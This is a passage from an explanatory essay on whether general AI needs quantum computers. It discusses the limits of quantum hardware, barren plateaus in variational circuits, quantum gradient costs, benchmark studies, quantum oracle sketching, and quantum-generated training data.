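The result also doesn't give faster algorithms for other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weaker assumption can serve many of the same purposes as the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Under this assumption, 3-SAT has no algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows like n^0.99, or like any other fixed power of n below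 1.

So the refutation weakens the theoretical case for quantum search but has no practical effect. People can't solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT either, which is a better reason to doubt that general AI needs quantum search. They find good routes, schedules and proofs by using structure and accepting imperfect answers. Fortnow writes that, apart from breaking codes, we are running out of real-world problems that would need a fast general method for problems like 3-SAT.

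### Current machines

Quantum computers are also still too small and unreliable for most of these algorithms. Eisert and Preskill (2025), in *Mind the gaps*, estimated that the most capable machines without error correction could run fewer than 10⁴ two-qubit operations in one computation, while a broadly useful machine might need to run about 10¹². Training a leading AI model takes around 10²⁶ operations. A Grover-like square-root saving, if one existed for training, would reduce that to around 10¹³, still about ten times what the broadly useful machine would run.

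To run for longer, a quantum computer has to combine many physical qubits into each logical qubit and repeatedly check them for errors. By the formula Gundlach and colleagues use, a logical qubit reliable enough for very long computations needs about 4,000 physical qubits if one physical operation in 1,000 fails, or about 900 if one in 10,000 fails.

Quantum error correction improved quickly in 2026. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Quantinuum's Helios, which uses electrically charged atoms as qubits, reached a record-low failure rate of 0.0005%. *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that each step up in the machine's error-correcting code cut errors about 12-fold on average, compared with about twofold for Google's machine in the earlier experiment that Eisert and Preskill describe. But even if every logical operation failed only 0.0005%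 of the time, a computation with 10¹² operations would have about five million errors.

You can't tell much about what a quantum computer can do from the number of logical qubits in a headline. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a machine with 30 logical qubits whose code detects errors but doesn't correct them. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reports a calculation on 70 logical qubits that would take ordinary supercomputers years, but this doesn't show an advantage on an AI task.

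Quantinuum and JPMorganChase have run small versions of HHL and an optimization algorithm on error-corrected qubits. Their largest optimization run used 12 logical qubits and 2,132 physical two-qubit operations, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026). The researchers said they had not established fault tolerance, meaning full protection from errors, for the whole computation. In December, Rehman (2026) reported in *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* that Helios had completed a fault-tolerant computation, with Nvidia graphics chips identifying errors as it ran.

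Machines like Helios, which use charged atoms, are accurate but slow. A two-qubit operation takes them tens of microseconds, compared with tens of nanoseconds for superconducting circuits. Gundlach and colleagues found that IonQ's Aria, which also uses charged atoms, was about a thousand times slower than superconducting machines and cost about a thousand times more per operation.

### Advances that would change the conclusion

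Matrix multiplication would benefit most from faster quantum operations. For the quantum method to break even at a width of 16,000, the cost gap would have to shrink from 10¹³ to about 16,000. When Gundlach and colleagues varied their assumptions about hardware and algorithms one at a time, the break-even date for matrix multiplication almost always stayed after 2050. Adding qubits faster hardly helped, because time limited the calculations before the number of qubits did. Quantum computers that use light might be much faster, but their problems are less well understood.

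Ordinary chips could also stop improving, perhaps in the 2030s, which would let quantum computers narrow the gap. General AI would need quantum hardware only if ordinary chips stopped improving before they were good enough for it, and even then optical or neuromorphic chips might continue the progress.

Working QRAM would help with large data sets, especially if combined with an exponential speed-up that works on real data. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a reliable QRAM might be as hard to build as the quantum computer itself, or impossible.

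New algorithms are the hardest advance to predict. Deep learning advanced largely through experiments, but researchers have had no large quantum computers to experiment on. The survey also can't properly assess quantum circuits trained as models, because nobody knows in advance how many steps their training takes. AI may speed up the search for quantum algorithms, but it can also find better algorithms for ordinary computers, as it did for matrix multiplication and 3-SAT in October 2026.

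## Learning with quantum circuits and quantum memory

Researchers can train a quantum circuit as the model itself, rather than use a quantum computer to speed up a neural network. Chang and Cerezo call this the most popular way to learn with a quantum computer in *A Primer on Quantum Machine Learning* (2025). It usually still relies on gradient descent. A newer method lets a small quantum computer learn from a data stream too large for it to store.

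### Circuits with adjustable gates

A variational quantum circuit contains gates with adjustable settings, which serve the same purpose as a neural network's weights. The quantum computer runs the circuit and measures the result. An ordinary computer then calculates the loss, changes the settings to reduce it, and sends the new settings back for another run.

One qubit is enough for a simple task. In Chang and Cerezo's example, the model has to tell whether a number x between −π and π lies in the middle half of that range. A simplified version of their circuit starts with a qubit in state 0, rotates it by the angle x, and then rotates it by an adjustable angle θ. If a measurement of 0 counts as +1 and a measurement of 1 counts as −1, the average output is

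cos(x + θ)

At θ = 0, the output is positive when x is in the middle half and negative when it is outside, so training has to bring θ to 0. The slope comes from running the same circuit at two other settings:

½ [cos(x + θ + π/2) − cos(x + θ − π/2)]

This formula, the parameter-shift rule, is exact for many common gates. But the quantum computer can only estimate the two outputs, because each run gives either +1 or −1. The average of N runs has a typical random error of up to 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 runs and 0.01 for 10,000.

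### Gradients that shrink with every qubit

That random error becomes a serious problem in larger circuits. Suppose each of n qubits has its own adjustable angle, and the output is the product of all n measurements. Its average is

cos θ₁ × cos θ₂ × … × cos θₙ

At random angles, the square of a sine or cosine averages ½, so the squared slope for any one setting averages 1/2ⁿ. With 50 qubits, a typical slope is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and distinguishing it from random error takes around 10¹⁵ runs. Gradient descent needed about as many examples to learn parity on 50 bits, for much the same reason.

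*Barren plateaus in quantum neural network training landscapes* (McClean, Boixo, Neven and colleagues, 2018) proved that gradients shrink exponentially with the number of qubits for a wide class of random circuits. In the paper's simulations of up to 24 qubits, the gradients shrank even though the output depended on measuring only two qubits. A deep random circuit mixes the qubits so thoroughly that almost all settings give nearly the same output. Researchers call such a flat region a barren plateau.

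Gradients can also shrink in ordinary deep networks, but McClean and colleagues point out two differences. The shrinkage in ordinary networks depends on the number of layers, while in quantum circuits it depends on the number of qubits, which usually makes the quantum case much worse. An ordinary computer can also calculate a tiny slope directly. In the example above, it would multiply the sines and cosines.

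Evolution strategies and other gradient-free methods don't help. *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026) explains that they leave the loss just as flat.

### Trainable circuits that ordinary computers can simulate

Giving the circuit less freedom can stop the slope from shrinking as qubits are added. If the 50-qubit example measured only the first qubit, its output would be cos θ₁, regardless of the number of qubits. But an ordinary computer could then replace the whole circuit by calculating one cosine.

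Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023), in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, argue that this trade-off is common. A circuit's output is a comparison between the input state and the measurement carried backwards through the gates. Both are vectors in a space with 4ⁿ dimensions. Two random vectors in such a large space are almost at right angles, so the comparison gives a number close to zero. The output can stay larger if the circuit keeps the measurement within a small part of the space, but an ordinary computer can then simulate the circuit by tracking only that part. Cerezo and colleagues found this possible for all the widely used remedies they examined, although some simulations need initial data from a quantum computer.

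They don't prove that it is always possible, and they give a contrived example where it seems not to be. A well-chosen starting point might also avoid the plateau in a circuit that is still hard to simulate. And large quantum circuits might work better than the theory predicts, as neural networks did.

An ordinary computer may be able to replace a quantum circuit without simulating it. *Prospects for quantum advantage in machine learning from the representability of functions* (Masot-Llima, Gil-Fuster and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits whose possible outputs can all be represented by an ordinary model, which a developer can train instead. It also identifies circuits for which neither simulation nor a substitute model is known to work.

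In October 2026, Kerenidis proposed a circuit meant to be both trainable and hard to simulate. It moves k particles among n positions, with one qubit for each position. The gradient shrinks only as a fixed power of n, while the time for the best known simulation grows exponentially with k. With 100 particles, an ordinary computer needs about 10¹⁵ operations for each answer.

Training this circuit would still be slow. Apart from a constant factor, the average squared slope is k³/n⁵, or about 4 × 10⁻⁷ for k = 100 particles and n = 300 qubits. Measuring a typical slope then takes about 2.4 million runs. Each gradient needs 4kn different circuits, or 120,000, for a total of about 3 × 10¹¹ runs. Even at a million runs per second, one training step would take more than three days. Fewer runs might be enough if training can use rougher gradients. Kerenidis also leaves open whether the circuit's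 outputs, though hard to simulate, would be useful for real tasks.

### The price of a quantum gradient

Quantum circuits have nothing as efficient as backpropagation. The parameter-shift rule needs two circuits for each setting, so one step for a model with a billion settings would need two billion circuits, each run many times. This is even less efficient than nudging a neural network's weights one at a time. *On quantum backpropagation, information reuse, and cheating measurement collapse* (Abbas, King and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a single gradient could take up to a day for a model with fewer than 10,000 settings.

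Backpropagation reuses intermediate values from the forward pass, but reading a quantum computer's intermediate state generally disturbs it. Abbas and colleagues show that a closely related type of non-quantum random process can be trained with about as much computation as a neural network, so random outputs alone aren't the problem.

There is a proof that no method can match backpropagation in general if the data consist of unknown quantum states and the computer measures one copy at a time. The proof doesn't cover ordinary data such as text, but no known method matches backpropagation for such data either. One candidate changes all the settings at random and needs only two circuits per estimate, but its error grows with the number of settings, as it does with evolution strategies.

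A quantum memory that holds many copies of a state would let the computer make "gentle" measurements, which barely disturb the copies, so it could reuse them. Abbas and colleagues use this approach to reduce the number of quantum operations for M settings from about M² to about M. However, their algorithm also needs an ordinary computer to maintain a description of the state that grows exponentially with the number of qubits. This is feasible for 20 to 40 qubits but not for large circuits.

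### Benchmarks against ordinary models

Many papers nevertheless report that quantum models do better. *Better than classical?* (Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld, 2024) found 55 relevant papers whose title or abstract mentioned quantum machine learning and the word "outperform". About 40% reported that a quantum model beat an ordinary one, and only three found that it didn't.

Bowles and colleagues, who work at the quantum-computing company Xanadu, then ran their own comparison of 12 popular quantum models with standard non-quantum models on 160 small data sets. The task in each was to sort examples into two categories. They simulated the quantum models with up to 18 qubits and no hardware errors. The non-quantum models did better overall, even though they weren't the best available. Most of the quantum models did about as well without entanglement, the quantum correlations between qubits that help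 make large circuits hard to simulate. Almost all the quantum models did especially badly on what should have been the easiest task, in which a flat boundary separates the two categories.

They explain how honest research could still produce so many positive results for quantum models. Suppose ordinary models average 65% accuracy and quantum models 55%, with some variation between designs. If 100 researchers each try 20 quantum designs and publish only the best, the published quantum models will average about 74%.

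Eighteen qubits are too few to show how large quantum models will perform. The study mainly weakens the earlier evidence for an advantage, since that evidence also came from small experiments.

### Quantum oracle sketching

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) proved that a small quantum computer can do certain learning tasks for which an ordinary computer would need far more memory. This is the best result in favor of quantum machine learning, and it doesn't depend on variational circuits.

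The method, quantum oracle sketching, avoids QRAM by using each piece of data once and then discarding it. It relies on an amplitude being able to point in any direction around a circle, not just be positive or negative. Turning the amplitude by 180 degrees flips its sign.

Suppose each of four items has the label "yes" or "no", and the computer receives 400 labeled examples, each drawn at random from the four items. Two qubits have four amplitudes, one for each item.

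1. When a "yes" item arrives, turn its amplitude by 1.8 degrees. When a "no" item arrives, do nothing.
2. Discard the sample and wait for the next one.
3. After 400 samples, each item has arrived about 100 times. The amplitudes of the "yes" items have turned by about 180 degrees, so their signs have flipped.

The computer has now done the first step of Grover's search without storing a list of labels. The result is slightly off because the samples are random. For example, an item that arrives 95 times turns by 171 degrees instead of 180. For N items and M samples, the error is proportional to N/M. The number of qubits needed grows with the logarithm of N, so 40 qubits can represent a trillion items.

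An algorithm that looks up the data Q times needs about N × Q² samples, and Zhao and colleagues prove that no method can reduce the Q² factor. This method is no use for Grover's search, which needs about √N lookups and would therefore require about N² samples.

The same limitation applies to parity. Chang and Cerezo describe a quantum algorithm that has a 50% chance of finding the hidden subset from a single superposition of all the labeled strings. But with 50 bits there are 2⁵⁰ strings, so building the superposition by oracle sketching would take around 10¹⁵ samples, while Gaussian elimination needs only about 50.

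Oracle sketching works better for linear algebra, where some quantum algorithms need few lookups. Zhao and colleagues apply it to solving linear equations, sorting examples into two categories, and summarizing data with many features by the direction in which the data vary most. For the last two tasks, the quantum computer produces a short description that an ordinary computer can use to handle any number of new examples.

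### The theorem on machine size

Suppose there are N examples with D features each, such as the words in a film review. According to the theorem, a quantum computer can learn to sort the examples from roughly N samples, and its size needs to grow only as a fixed power of log D. No ordinary machine with memory proportional to D raised to any power below 1, such as D^0.99, can do this in general from the same number of samples, even with unlimited computing time.

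To prove such limits, Zhao and colleagues construct data in which each useful fact is spread over successive blocks of N noisy samples. A machine has to combine what it remembers from one block with what it sees in the next. With S bits of memory, it can carry at most S bits from block to block. In M samples there are about M/N such transitions, so the machine can collect at most about S × M/N bits. If the task requires K bits, then

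S × M ≥ N × K

apart from a constant factor. A machine with too little memory therefore needs more samples. If the data also keep changing while the rule behind them stays the same, the number of extra samples can grow faster than any fixed power of N.

Unlike the case for Shor's algorithm, this proof doesn't assume that ordinary computers have no undiscovered fast method. The data that are hard for ordinary computers are artificial, but the quantum method works on any data that meet its conditions. For sorting examples into categories, each example can have only a few non-zero features, small errors in the data mustn't change the answer too much, and new examples mustn't lie too close to the boundary between categories.

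### How much memory it saves

Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much memory the quantum method would save on real data. The tasks were to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and to distinguish types of blood cell by their gene activity. With fewer than 60 logical qubits, the quantum method could match ordinary methods that also discard the data as they go but use about 10,000 times as much memory. Ordinary methods that store the data used about a million times as much. Circuits with around 60 logical qubits were too large to simulate, so the quantum method's accuracy was calculated from theory.

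But a million times 60 is only 60 million stored numbers, which take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each and fit easily on a phone. The comparison also counts one logical qubit as one stored number, although a logical qubit may require thousands of physical ones. The tests are evidence that the quantum method's memory needs grow much more slowly, but the method offers no practical saving at this size.

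Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with memory roughly proportional to N can do the same tasks in a comparable number of steps. It may also finish sooner, because its operations are faster. A collection of 10¹³ tokens, about the size used to train a leading language model, takes up 40 terabytes at four bytes per token, which fits on two large hard drives. A quantum computer performing 20,000 corrected steps per second would need 16 years to read the collection once, even at one step per token. Many of the operations could run in parallel, which might shorten this considerably.

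These tasks are also much simpler than training a language model. The film-review classifier gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, so it ignores word order. A language model learns many layers of non-linear processing, which none of the theorems covers. Kerenidis accepts the result as a concrete quantum advantage but treats it as the quantum counterpart of traditional machine learning, separate from deep learning. In *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*, Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026) include it among the quantum advantages that don't depend on speed. They add that a definitive advantage on real-world problems has been hard to establish.

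The method could be valuable for particle colliders and telescopes, which can produce more data than is practical to store. But if the brain works classically, the theorem limits people too. A person can't solve a case that requires more memory than a brain has, so general AI doesn't have to solve it to match human abilities.

### Quantum computers as a source of training data

Spiropulu and Neven also expect quantum computers to produce data for training AI. Ordinary computers have difficulty accurately simulating molecules and materials in which many electrons strongly affect one another, so a model trained on those simulations learns their errors. A quantum computer could calculate more accurate training examples.

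Proteins are one possible use. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from a database that scientists took fifty years to build. Much less data exists on proteins attached to membranes or to other molecules. Google and the University of California, Berkeley, have shown that quantum simulations of atomic nuclei can help reveal the shapes of small organic molecules, and Spiropulu and Neven hope to extend the method to proteins. They also mention the hot, dense matter inside a fusion reactor just before ignition, and estimate that one second of experimental data on it would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars.

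Eisert and Preskill, who are more cautious about quantum machine learning, also expect quantum simulations to supply useful training data for models of such materials. Tomašev and colleagues cite proofs that data from a quantum computer can let an ordinary model do things it otherwise couldn't. Such data is a good reason to build quantum computers, but the trained model would still run on ordinary chips. Spiropulu and Neven compare a quantum computer used this way to a programmable physics or chemistry laboratory, which human scientists also need.

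Spiropulu and Neven's other main example is factoring. They argue that AI on ordinary chips can't learn to factor large numbers efficiently, because the required training and computation grow exponentially with the length of the number. They may well be right, but this is unproven. The evidence is that nobody has found a fast method for ordinary computers in about fifty years of trying. But people can't factor such numbers either, and an AI that needed the answer could send the number to a quantum computer.

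Spiropulu and Neven also think an AI with quantum hardware could beat an ordinary one at chess or Go. Programs on ordinary chips already beat the best human players at both, so quantum hardware would only take AI further beyond human ability. Their broadest argument, that the most advanced AI will eventually use the most powerful kind of computing physics allows, is also about going beyond human ability. They predict that AI will have merged with quantum computing by around 2050, a century after the field began. Even if they are right, general AI could arrive on ordinary chips long before then.
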